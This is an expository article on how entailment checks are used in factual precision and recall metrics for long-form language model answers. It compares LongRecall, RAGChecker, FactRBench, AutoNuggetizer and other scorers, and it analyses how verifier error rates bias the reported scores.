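# Entailment checking in factual recall and precision metrics for long-form text

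## What an entailment check does in a long-form metric

Language models often answer a question with several paragraphs of text, and researchers cannot check the factuality of every answer by hand. The automatic scores they use instead mostly work on short statements. A program splits the answer into pieces and compares them with some trusted text. The entailment check is the yes-or-no decision, made for each comparison, about whether one text *entails* the other, meaning that a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. The *verifier* is the system that produces this decision, either a small trained classifier or a large language model with a written prompt. Only pairs that pass the check count towards the score.

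The metric splits an answer before grading it because whole answers, and even single sentences, often mix supported and unsupported information. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences held an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. In the paper's illustration, two thirds of the pieces in one answer are right and a tenth in another, but a rule that demands full support gives both answers zero. *FActScore* therefore scores "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each.

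A statement also has to make sense on its own. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) complain in *VERISCORE* that the FActScore procedure produces lines such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "His" refers to. A short, self-contained statement from the answer is a *generated fact*, or a *claim* when the issue is whether it is correct. A *reference fact* is a short statement that a complete answer should contain, taken from a reference answer or a set of source texts.

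### Precision and recall

*Factual precision* is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports. If $A$ is the set of claims and $E$ the evidence, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[E \text{ supports } a]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it does not.

*Factual recall* is the share of reference facts that the answer covers. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, write $F$ for the reference facts, $G$ for the generated facts and $C(f,G)$ for the generated facts that entail a given reference fact $f$:

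$$R = \frac{\text{number of reference facts } f \text{ for which } C(f,G) \text{ is not empty}}{|F|}$$

A reference fact counts if some set of generated facts entails it. Suppose the reference fact is "Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film Inception", and the answer says in one place that Nolan directed Inception and in another that it came out in 2010. Only the two statements together entail the reference fact. An answer with 30 generated facts has over a billion subsets, too many to check for every reference fact. LongRecall, like other metrics of its kind, therefore first uses a fast similarity filter to pick a few *candidates* and sends only these to the verifier.

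The two scores can differ widely. Min and colleagues give a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession and became queen, so it has high precision and low recall. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured both scores for six models from 2024 and 2025. On a set of general writing prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. But on another set, of prompts that call for long factual answers, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

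### Why a similar statement can fail

The filter outputs only an *alignment*, a proposed and still unchecked pairing. Ardestani and colleagues illustrate the problem with the fact that Christopher Nolan directed Inception. A similarity filter might well match this fact with "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" or a statement that Nolan directed Tenet. Both are on topic and share words with the reference fact, but neither establishes who directed Inception. The reference fact rewritten in the passive, however, should pass the entailment check.

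Filters that compare meanings have the same problem. They turn each statement into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are, which helps with synonyms such as "car" and "automobile". But the closeness reflects subject matter, and Ardestani and colleagues warn that such a filter can align "Nobel Prize in Literature" with "Nobel Peace Prize". An answer that wrongly says a novelist won the peace prize would then get credit for that claim. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, reprints an older and even harder test pair, whose sentences share most of their words but have opposed meanings: "Capital punishment is a catalyst for more crime" and "Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime".

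### Which text has to support which

Similarity is the same in both directions, and entailment is not. "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" does not entail that he directed Inception, but a reader who accepts that he directed Inception will certainly conclude that he is a filmmaker. It is therefore necessary to fix which text is the *premise*, the one the reader accepts, and which is the *hypothesis*, the one in question:

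- For recall, the answer is the premise and the reference fact is the hypothesis.
- For precision, the evidence is the premise and the answer's claim is the hypothesis.

Under annotation guidelines that Poliak quotes, the hypothesis must also follow in full, so it fails if any part of it goes beyond the premise. Extra detail in an answer therefore doesn't lower recall, but it can lower precision. An answer that names Nolan as the director of Inception entails the vaguer reference fact that he is a filmmaker, so it counts as recalling that fact. The same claim fails the precision check if the evidence establishes only that he is a filmmaker.

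A verifier can also get the direction wrong because of its training. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, point out that paraphrases entail each other, whereas ordinary entailment needs to hold in only one direction. For example, "Australian Prime Minister John Howard" entails that Howard is a political representative of Australia, but the two are not paraphrases. They built their training data from paraphrases and acknowledge that it captures a narrower relation than ordinary entailment. A model trained this way might reject answers when measuring recall because they are more precise than the reference.

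### Entailment, textual entailment and truth

In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. This definition is a poor fit for scoring text, and Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, show that it is too demanding in some cases and too lax in others. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country, while a contradiction strictly entails everything. A recall metric that used this definition would have to give full marks to any answer that contradicted itself once.

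Language processing uses a looser relation, *textual entailment*. Under the standard definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats from earlier rounds of that competition, a text T entails a text H if an ordinary reader of T would conclude that H is most likely true. The guidelines in Poliak's survey let annotators assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, and tell them to accept inferences that are very probable but not certain. For example, if a text says that a man's office is in Century City, annotators may conclude that he works there, even though it is possible that he never goes to the office.

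Korman and colleagues propose dropping the reference to likelihood from the definition of entailment and asking whether a typical reader would be *justified in inferring* H from T. They give the case of John, who entered a raffle with a million tickets. Any reader would infer that John most likely lost, but the text leaves the result open. They also argue that whether an inference is justified depends on the reader. A chemist can go from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" to the same statement about FeSO₄·7H₂O, but most other people cannot. For a metric that scores specialist answers, somebody therefore has to decide whose background knowledge the verifier should apply. Goyal and Durrett go further and call entailment inherently subjective, so we should expect some disagreement among human labellers.

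Both kinds of entailment are separate from truth in the world. A pair in Poliak's survey has the premise that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany and the hypothesis that he is a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, but the label is "not entailed" because nothing in the premise supports it. A language model with Becker's titles in its training data may wrongly accept this pair. A false hypothesis can also be entailed. Korman and colleagues note that "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese". *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines entailment for a human who "reads (and trusts)" the text, whether or not the text deserves that trust.

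Min and colleagues deliberately define precision as support by a chosen source rather than as global truth. In their error analysis, annotators marked as unsupported a claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper Românul. Arbore's own Wikipedia page does not mention this, but the newspaper's page does. The recall formula does not include truth at all. If the reference contains a mistake and the answer repeats it, the answer still counts as covering that reference fact.

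### From word overlap to claim-by-claim scores

People measured recall by hand twenty years before FActScore. In 2003 the question-answering track of TREC, a series of shared evaluations for search systems, had assessors list the facts, or "nuggets", for each question, mark the vital ones, and look for the nuggets in every system's answer. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in order to automate it. The Pyramid method of 2004 did much the same for summaries, and weighted each fact by the number of reference summaries that contained it.

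Automatic metrics of that period counted words. ROUGE, also from 2004, measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with a reference, and in 2021 it was still the most widely used summarization metric. But Goyal and Durrett report, citing earlier studies, that neither ROUGE nor a later metric that compares learned word representations tracks factual consistency.

Around 2019, researchers began to check summaries with *NLI classifiers*, models trained on natural language inference data to label a text pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The source document was the premise and a summary sentence was the hypothesis. Goyal and Durrett found two problems with this approach: the training pairs did not look much like machine-written sentences, and a single label per sentence did not show which part was wrong. They instead judged each grammatical link between two words separately.

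Entailment-based recall appeared soon afterwards. In *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, Zhang and Bansal (2021) kept the Pyramid method's human-written facts but used an NLI classifier to decide whether a summary entails each one. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "not present" class because their annotators had recorded only whether a fact was present or absent. Merging the two doesn't affect recall, because a summary fails to cover a fact whether it contradicts the fact or omits it.

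FActScore then applied claim-by-claim checking to language models' open-ended answers, measuring precision. ChatGPT scored 58.3% on biographies in 2023, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. VeriScore, introduced in 2024, uses Google Search results as evidence, and its extractor skips opinions, advice and other unverifiable content.

### Recall at a fixed K

Recall lagged behind precision once answers became open-ended, partly because precision is easier to set up. The evaluator can see from a claim what to look for, and VeriScore uses each claim as its search query. To find missing facts, somebody must first decide what a complete answer would contain. Min and colleagues left recall to future work, and advised reporting the number of facts per answer and the share of prompts a model declines to answer.

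Precision alone is easy to exploit, though. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, who used factuality scores to train models, observe that a model could score very high by making only the one statement it is most confident in. The usual defence was *recall at K*. In VeriScore's version, with $S$ for the number of supported claims in the answer,

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of facts a good answer should have. If $K$ is 20, an answer with 10 supported claims gets 0.5, and one with 20 or with 60 gets 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of this figure and precision, so a one-line answer no longer wins.

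This does penalize brevity, but it is only a count. A biography of Mary I with twenty supported statements about her parents and childhood would get full recall at $K = 20$ without explaining how she came to the throne. The metric has no list of reference facts, so it cannot identify which ones are missing. Its only entailment check is the precision check, which tests whether the evidence entails each claim, and it never checks whether the answer entails the facts it should contain. Huang and Chen's formula doesn't even depend on support, since it divides the total number of statements by $K$, supported or not.

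The value of $K$ is also unstable. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of facts extracted from the responses of all the models under test, so adding terser models can lower the median and raise an unchanged answer's recall. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle for this reason and add that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

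Identifying what an answer leaves out requires a list of what it should include, and such a list can penalize good answers. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, which still describes recall as less studied than precision, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about which traditional dishes use a given ingredient. Two answers can name different valid dishes and be equally good, yet the recall formula would lower each answer's score for every listed dish it left out. Chen and colleagues therefore replace some single facts with thresholds, such as naming at least two of seven listed dishes, and give smaller credit for each further dish.

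## How current metrics carry out the check

Metrics released since 2024 differ in how they decide whether an answer covers each reference fact. Some give the verifier two short statements at a time, others give it one statement and a whole answer, and one scorer compares blocks of three sentences. These choices affect how much context the verifier has, how often the metric has to run it, and whether a person can later find out why a fact did or did not count.

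### LongRecall step by step

LongRecall keeps its filters and its entailment check apart, which makes it fairly easy to follow. After cutting both texts into facts, the program takes each reference fact through these steps:

1. A *lexical filter* picks the generated facts that share the most words with the reference fact.
2. The verifier checks whether these candidates entail the reference fact. If they do, the fact counts as covered and the program stops there.
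3. If they do not, a *semantic filter* looks for candidates with a similar meaning, leaving out the pairs that the verifier has already rejected.
4. The verifier checks the new candidates. If it rejects these too, the fact counts as uncovered.

The Size of the facts affects recall. If the reference facts are long and the generated facts are short, a single generated fact can rarely entail a reference fact, so recall falls even when the answer contains the right information. In LongRecall, Ardestani and colleagues therefore base the size of the facts on the reference. If the reference is a list, the program splits the answer with simple rules that look for numbers, bullets, colons and brackets. If annotators have divided the reference into sentences or clauses, it divides the answer in the same way. If the reference has neither kind of structure, they suggest having a language model break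 both texts into atomic facts, as FActScore does. A fact in LongRecall can therefore contain several pieces of information. A fact from a list, for example, usually consists of an anchor, such as a person's name, and a sentence of evidence. After the split, a language model replaces pronouns and vague descriptions with names.

The lexical filter uses a variant of Jaccard similarity. If $W(f)$ and $W(g)$ are the sets of words in the reference fact and the generated fact, then

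$$J(f,g) = \frac{|W(f) \cap W(g)|}{|W(f) \cup W(g)|}$$

which is the number of words they share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. The variant tolerates small differences in spelling. To rank close candidates, the filter also measures the longest sequence of characters that occurs in the same order in both facts. Ardestani and colleagues tried a range of settings by hand on 50 samples from each of their three test sets. They settled on thresholds of 0.30 to 0.40 for word overlap and 0.60 to 0.80 for the character measure.

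The reference fact "Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film Inception" and its passive version contain 9 different words between them and share 7, so the passive version scores 0.78 if only exact matches count. "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" shares 2 of 10 with the reference fact and scores 0.20, so it would not pass the lexical filter. The semantic filter could still propose it, because that filter compares meanings with a Gemini embedding model and keeps candidates whose cosine similarity to the reference fact is above a threshold of 0.60 to 0.65. (Cosine similarity is 1 when the two facts' embeddings point in the same direction.) The lexical filter runs first because it takes little compute and most of its proposals are right. The whole program takes 3.5 to 5 seconds per question.

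The verifier is a language model. The published tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 32B, both from 2024. When the filter finds one strong candidate, the model receives a *one-to-one* prompt with the candidate and the reference fact, and outputs "Match" or "No Match".

### Several facts that together entail one

When the filter finds several candidates, the model receives a *multiple-choice* prompt instead. It can choose the best single candidate or the smallest set that together entails the reference fact. Ardestani and colleagues found that three candidates were enough in nearly all cases. Three candidates have only 7 non-empty subsets, all of which the model considers in one prompt.

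An answer that names the director in one sentence and gives the year in another can therefore get credit. But the program can still miss it, because it drops rejected pairs between the two filters. Suppose the two generated facts are "Christopher Nolan directed Inception" and "Inception came out in 2010". Their word overlap with the reference fact is 0.57 and 0.20, so the lexical filter proposes only the first. A strict verifier rejects it because it does not give the year. The semantic filter may then propose the second fact without the first, and the verifier rejects that too because it does not name the director. The reference fact is then marked as uncovered, even though the answer contains all of it. Letting later checks combine rejected candidates with new ones would avoid this but make the prompts longer.

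Joint entailment is not always the right rule. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt much like the multiple-choice one to test programs that extract facts. GPT-4o receives a fact written by a person and a list of extracted facts, and picks the extracted fact that supports it. If it would have to combine several, it must answer "None of the above". This makes sense for testing an extractor, since a program that separates a cause from its effect has lost the connection between them. It would be a harsh rule for recall, because a reader of the answer sees both sentences.

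### The film-director example

Ardestani and colleagues illustrate the check with the question of which European film directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference answer lists four directors. For each director, the table below gives the closest statement in the generated answer, what the entailment check should decide, and the result from a simpler metric that looks for the exact name.

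| Reference fact | Closest statement in the answer | Correct decision | Exact-name metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico Fellini blended fantasy and autobiography and directed 8½ (1963) | "Il Maestro" directed Eight and a Half in the 1960s, which merged imagination with personal experience | Accept | Not covered |
| Jean-Luc Godard revolutionized European cinema with À bout de souffle (1960) | Vincenzo Caputo, a contemporary director, draws inspiration from Godard's films | Discard | Covered |
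| Ingmar Bergman was a master of existential cinema in the 1960s | Bergman Jr., Ingmar's son, belongs to a contemporary wave of stylists | Discard | Covered |
| Ryszard Boleslawski directed Les Misérables and shaped early European cinema | Richard Boleslavsky's 1935 adaptation of Les Misérables has influenced many | Accept | Not covered |

The check should discard the Godard pair because the answer mentions him only as background in a statement about Caputo. That statement implies that Godard made films with visual motifs worth borrowing, but not that he made À bout de souffle or changed European cinema. The Bergman pair should also fail, because the two texts are about different people. The shared surname is enough to align them, and the mention of "Ingmar" makes the match look even better.

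The exact-name metric gets all four decisions wrong, but it gives a recall of 2 out of 4, the same as a metric that gets all four right. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could not tell the two metrics apart.

Word overlap does not help much here either. Based on exact matches in the text as printed, the correct Fellini pair scores about 0.12 and the wrong Godard pair about 0.16, both well below LongRecall's threshold. If the pairs reach the verifier, they probably do so through the semantic filter, so the entailment check has to distinguish them.

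The Fellini pair is also less clear than the table suggests. The answer never gives Fellini's name, so the match depends on outside knowledge that "Il Maestro" is his nickname. The reference fact gives the year 1963, and the answer says only "1960s". If every part of the hypothesis has to follow from the premise, the pair passes only if the verifier may also use outside knowledge to supply the date. Ardestani and colleagues treat the pair as a valid match, but in their later error analysis they mark the verifier wrong for accepting a general term where the reference requires a specific year. The prompt should probably state which details are essential, because otherwise the verifier has no rule for deciding.

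### A graph of entailments

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses no similarity filter and compares nearly all statements with one another. It measures recall against a set of source texts and calls the result comprehensiveness. A language model breaks the response and the sources into atomic statements, rewrites these so that they make sense alone, and splits compound statements, so that "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two. The model then rates each source statement from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, and the metric discards those below 3.5. A 3 means that the fact could appear in an extended answer but a concise one does not need it.

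The verifier, also a language model, labels pairs of statements as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Wherever one statement entails another, the metric draws an arrow from the first to the second. A source statement counts as covered if a path of arrows leads to it from at least one statement in the response. Suppose the response contains "Nolan directed Inception", and the sources contain "Nolan has directed a feature film" and "Nolan is a filmmaker". If the verifier finds that the first statement entails the second and the second entails the third, both source statements count as covered, even if it misses that the first entails the third.

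Before computing the score, the metric merges statements that entail each other, either directly or through a loop of arrows in the graph, so that repetition in the sources doesn't change the result. If three sources state a fact that the response covers and one source states a fact that it omits, the score is 1/2 instead of the 3/4 it would be without merging. The graph also gives the smallest set of statements that the response would have to add for full recall. If a response omits both "Nolan directed Inception" and "Nolan is a filmmaker", only the first is in this set, because adding it would also cover the second.

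All this requires a lot of comparisons. The metric checks response statements against source statements in both directions, and every source statement against every other. With $n_R$ response statements and $n_C$ source statements, the number of relations is

$$2\,n_R\,n_C + n_C\,(n_C - 1)$$

For 20 response statements and 60 source statements, this gives 2,400 + 3,540 = 5,940 relations. Only 1,200 of them test whether a response statement entails a source statement. The rest are used for merging and for paths. The second term grows with the square of the number of source statements, so doubling that number to 120 raises the total to 19,080.

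The path rule also assumes that entailment carries over along a chain. Strict logical entailment does, but the looser textual entailment may not. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of being right given the previous one, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. This is a practical concern because one example in the verifier's prompt labels as entailment the step from Sarah having read her new book every night to Sarah enjoying it. Most people would probably guess that she does, but she might be studying for an exam, and an evaluator who wants strict support would call the pair neutral.

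Another limitation is that each entailment check starts from a single statement, so a source statement counts as uncovered if it follows only from two response statements combined. Splitting compound statements makes this less common, but it doesn't help when the source statement is about a connection between two things, such as a cause and its effect.

The verifier also receives the two statements without the surrounding text. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to misclassifications, and suggest that it is probably why the graph did worse in their tests than two alternatives they built. One alternative turns the texts into questions and compares only answers to the same question, which avoids most of the comparisons. The other is a *single-prompt judge*, a language model that receives the question, the sources and the response together and lists the covered and missing facts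 without checking each pair separately.

### One claim against a whole text

A metric can also check one claim at a time with a whole text as the premise, which is a middle way between isolated pairs and a single prompt for everything. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up passages and writes an answer from them. Llama 3 70B extracts claims from the system's answer and from a reference answer, then decides whether a text entails each claim. For recall, it checks each claim from the reference answer against the system's whole answer. For precision, it checks each claim from the system's answer against the whole reference answer.

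The check works with any text as the premise, so RAGChecker also applies it to the retrieved passages to find out where an error came from. If a retrieved passage entails a claim but the reference answer does not, the claim counts as noise that the system copied from its sources. If neither entails the claim, it counts as a hallucination. A correct claim that no passage entails counts as the system's own knowledge.

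"Correct" here means only that the reference answer entails the claim. A true and relevant claim from a good passage counts as an error if the reference answer leaves it out. Ru and colleagues assume that the reference answer is complete, which seems optimistic because GPT-4 expanded short answers into long ones for six of their ten subject areas. An incomplete reference answer matters much less for their recall score, which does not penalize additional claims.

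*FactRBench*, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues introduce along with their extraction program VeriFact, uses the same kind of check for recall. It has 1,096 questions from two sources, and each source has its own kind of reference facts:

- For 649 prompts from real users of language models, four models from 2024 wrote answers. VeriFact extracted the facts and kept those that web evidence supported.
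- For 447 questions from Reddit, the reference facts come from human answers with more than 35 upvotes.

When scoring a new answer, Llama 3.3 70B receives one reference fact and the whole answer. It replies "Yes" if the answer supports the fact and "No" if the answer does not support it or is irrelevant. The precision check in the same benchmark instead labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, using web pages that Liu and colleagues saved in advance.

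The four models contributed about 71 reference facts per answer, so pooling their answers would give around 280 facts for each prompt. Without a merging step like the one in the comprehensiveness graph, a fact that all four models mention would count four times, which would favour answers that repeat what most models say. Liu and colleagues also warn that the recall measured for these four models may be too high, since some of the reference facts come from their own answers.

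When the whole answer is the premise, the metric can measure recall without extracting facts from the answer, so errors in that extraction cannot affect the score. Liu and colleagues had four annotators review 451 facts from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking program, and about 13% were incomplete. In one of their examples, an answer says that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact omits the condition, which makes the claim much stronger. In a separate experiment, they had people complete such facts and reran the precision check, and 24.9% of the completed facts received a different label. Reference facts are still extracted, however, so an omitted condition there would distort recall too.

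### Up to ten facts in one prompt

Whole-answer checks need fewer model calls if one prompt contains several hypotheses. *AutoNuggetizer*, which Pradeep and colleagues built to automate the TREC nugget method, works this way. GPT-4o builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most twelve words long, from documents related to the question. It labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the system keeps the 20 most important. To score an answer, GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and up to ten nuggets, and returns a list with one label per nugget: support, partial support or no support.

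The prompt asks whether the passage captures the nugget fully, partially or not at all. It does not mention entailment or define "partially". The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support, so partial support earns no credit.

One of their examples is an answer about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. GPT-4o labelled five sample nuggets for it as follows:

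| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Support |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No support |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Support |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partial support |

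If these five nuggets were the whole list, the main score would be 2 out of 4 vital nuggets, or 0.5. Over all five, the strict score would be 0.4, and half credit for partial support would raise it to 0.6. Without half credit, a "partially" label counts the same as a rejection, so the score depends on where the verifier draws the line between "fully" and "partially". A verifier that uses the middle label often will produce lower recall than one that rarely uses it, even if both agree on which nuggets are entirely absent.

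### Three sentences at a time

The most recent of these scorers compares chunks of text instead of extracting facts. It was used in a 2026 task at CheckThat!, a series of competitions on automated fact-checking. Participants had to write a full fact-checking article from a claim, a verdict and a collection of web pages. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), who took part, describe the scorer in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*. It cuts each article and a human-written one into chunks of three sentences, then runs an NLI classifier on the pairs. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and is by far the oldest verifier among these scorers.

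For each chunk of the machine-written article, the scorer takes the highest entailment probability with any chunk of the human-written one, and averages these values. It does the same from the other side and then averages the two results. With article chunks $g_1, \dots, g_m$, reference chunks $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and $p$ for the classifier's entailment probability,

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, p(g_i, r_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, p(r_j, g_i)\right)$$

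The average over the article's chunks is closer to precision, and the average over the reference's chunks is closer to recall. Suppose an article has two chunks with best probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the reference has three, with 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 0.5.

The scorer uses the probabilities directly, without converting them to yes-or-no decisions. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but makes the score hard to interpret, since ten chunks with a probability of 0.3 each contribute as much as three certain matches and seven complete failures.

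The fixed chunks are a bigger problem. Three sentences can contain six or more facts, and all of them have to follow from a single chunk of the other text. If an article presents the same facts as the reference but in a different order, facts that share a chunk in one text may be in different chunks in the other. No pair of chunks would then show entailment, even though no fact is missing. LongRecall's multiple-choice prompt is meant for this situation, and the CheckThat! scorer has nothing comparable.

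Entailment between the articles is one of four equally weighted parts of the competition score, and two others are about citations. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, classifies whether the text of the cited page supports each sentence that has a citation. The part called "citation recall" is the share of these sentences that pass, which is closer to factual precision despite the name. The last part, the share of the supplied web pages that the article cites at least once, involves no entailment check.

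### What each choice gains and loses

| Metric | Premise | Hypothesis | Verifier | Labels | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRecall | One generated fact or a small set | One reference fact | Gemini 1.5 Flash or Qwen 2.5 32B | Match, no match | Share of reference facts with a match |
| Comprehensiveness graph | One statement | One statement | General-purpose language model | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Share of merged source statements that a path reaches |
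| RAGChecker | Whole answer (recall) or whole reference answer (precision) | One claim | Llama 3 70B | Entailed, not entailed | Share of entailed claims in each direction, then harmonic mean |
| FactRBench (recall) | Whole answer | One reference fact | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes, no | Share of reference facts with "yes" |
| AutoNuggetizer | Whole answer | Up to ten nuggets, with a label for each | GPT-4o | Support, partial support, no support | Share of vital nuggets with full support |
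| CheckThat! 2026 (entailment part) | Three-sentence chunk | Three-sentence chunk | RoBERTa classifier | Entailment probability | Mean of the best probabilities, averaged over both directions |

The number of relations or prompts needed varies by a factor of about a thousand. For an answer with 20 facts and a list of 60 reference facts, the comprehensiveness graph needs 5,940 relations. LongRecall needs at most about 120 prompts if it uses one per fact at each stage, and fewer when the first check succeeds or a filter finds no candidates. RAGChecker and FactRBench need 60 prompts for recall, and AutoNuggetizer's method would need 6. These counts somewhat overstate the differences in computation, since a prompt containing a whole answer is much longer than one containing two short statements. The CheckThat! scorer would run its classifier a few hundred times for articles of ordinary length,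 but the classifier is small, so this takes little computation.

More context helps when the meaning of a sentence depends on its neighbours. If an answer reports a theory and rejects it two sentences later, an extractor may produce the theory as a plain fact, and a pairwise verifier cannot detect the rejection. A verifier with the whole answer can, but its input also includes everything else that resembles the reference fact. In the film-director example, the whole answer contains Godard's name, a list of influential directors and several remarks about shaping European cinema, which a verifier could wrongly combine into support for the Godard fact. Ardestani and colleagues make a similar objection to single-prompt judges, which they say overlook details in long inputs and sometimes match a reference fact with itself. Checking one fact at a time against the whole answer should reduce both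 risks, although the verifier still has to find the relevant sentence.

A person who wants to dispute a score needs to know which text the verifier relied on. LongRecall's accepted pairs are short enough to read, and the graph shows the path to each covered statement. RAGChecker and FactRBench identify the missing facts but don't show which sentence justified a "yes". AutoNuggetizer prompts the model not to explain its labels. With the CheckThat! scorer, one can look up the best-matching pair of chunks, but not which of the six sentences produced the probability. Asking the verifier to quote its evidence would fix much of this for the whole-answer metrics and make each reply only slightly longer.

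## How verifier errors change the score

Most of these metrics count yes-or-no decisions, so it is possible to work out how wrong decisions change the result. A verifier can reject a reference fact that the answer covers, which lowers recall, or accept one that the answer does not cover, which raises it. Let $c$ be the true coverage, meaning the share of reference facts that the answer really covers. The *true acceptance rate* $s$ is the share of covered facts that the verifier accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* $f$ is the share of uncovered facts that it accepts. The expected value of the reported recall is then

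$$r = sc + f(1-c)$$

where the first term comes from correct matches and the second from false ones.

This formula assumes only that each reference fact has a definite correct label, covered or not covered, and that $s$ and $f$ are the rates for the facts the metric actually scores, including any errors from extraction and filtering. Errors on different facts can be dependent, which affects how far a score differs from $r$ but not $r$ itself. Many of the results below also need a much riskier assumption, that $s$ and $f$ stay the same from one system to the next. The formula also works for precision, with claims in place of reference facts and the true precision in place of $c$.

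### Lenient and strict verifiers

Suppose an answer covers half of the reference facts. A lenient verifier with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.28$ gives an expected recall of

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.28 \times 0.5 = 0.615$$

and a strict one with $s = 0.80$ and $f = 0.05$ gives 0.425. The scores differ by 19 points although the answer is the same. These rates are only illustrative, but Ardestani and colleagues did find one lenient and one strict verifier when they tested LongRecall.

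The *score bias* is the difference between the reported and the true recall:

$$r - c = f(1-c) - (1-s)c$$

The reported score is right on average when $c = f/(f + 1 - s)$, but only because the two kinds of error cancel. Below this threshold the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. The threshold is about 0.85 for the lenient verifier and 0.20 for the strict one, so the lenient verifier overrates most answers and the strict one underrates most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect.

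*Match precision*, the share of accepted facts that the answer really covers, is $sc/r$. It depends on $c$ as well as on the verifier:

| True coverage | Verifier | Reported recall | Match precision | Share of rejected facts that the answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lenient | 0.347 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | Strict | 0.125 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | Lenient | 0.615 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | Strict | 0.425 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
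| 0.9 | Lenient | 0.883 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | Strict | 0.725 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

When the answer covers only a tenth of the facts, almost three quarters of the lenient verifier's matches are false. Its error rates are unchanged, but there are nine uncovered facts for every covered one, and it accepts 28% of the uncovered ones. The same verifier will therefore have much higher match precision on a test set in which half of the pairs are true matches than on poor answers.

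The last column matters to anyone who uses a list of missing facts to improve an answer. If the strict verifier checks an answer that covers 90% of the facts, about two thirds of the facts it lists as missing are already in the answer.

### When the order of two systems reverses

If two systems A and B have the same error rates, the terms in $f$ cancel and the gap between their scores is

$$r_A - r_B = (s-f)(c_A - c_B)$$

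The ranking stays correct as long as $s$ is greater than $f$, but the gap shrinks. A true difference of 10 points becomes 6.7 points with the lenient verifier and 7.5 with the strict one, which makes small differences harder to tell from chance. The number of reference facts needed to detect a given gap grows roughly with $1/(s-f)^2$, so detecting it with the lenient verifier takes about 2.2 times as many facts as with a perfect one.

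A verifier's error rates may differ between systems because systems write differently. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) studied five verifiers that decide whether a document supports a claim. They tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the document, and to accept unsupported claims that shared many. A system that paraphrases would therefore have a lower $s$ than one that copies.

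Suppose the paraphrasing system covers 60% of the reference facts and the verifier accepts 70% of those. The copying system covers only 50%, but the verifier accepts 95% of those. With $f = 0.05$ for both, the scores are

$$r_{\text{paraphrase}} = 0.70 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.44$$

$$r_{\text{copy}} = 0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.50$$

The better system scores 6 points lower. A smaller difference in $s$ would also reverse the order, since the two systems tie when the paraphrasing system's $s$ is 0.80. If the verifier also accepts more of the copying system's false matches, as the results on word overlap suggest it might, an even smaller difference would be enough.

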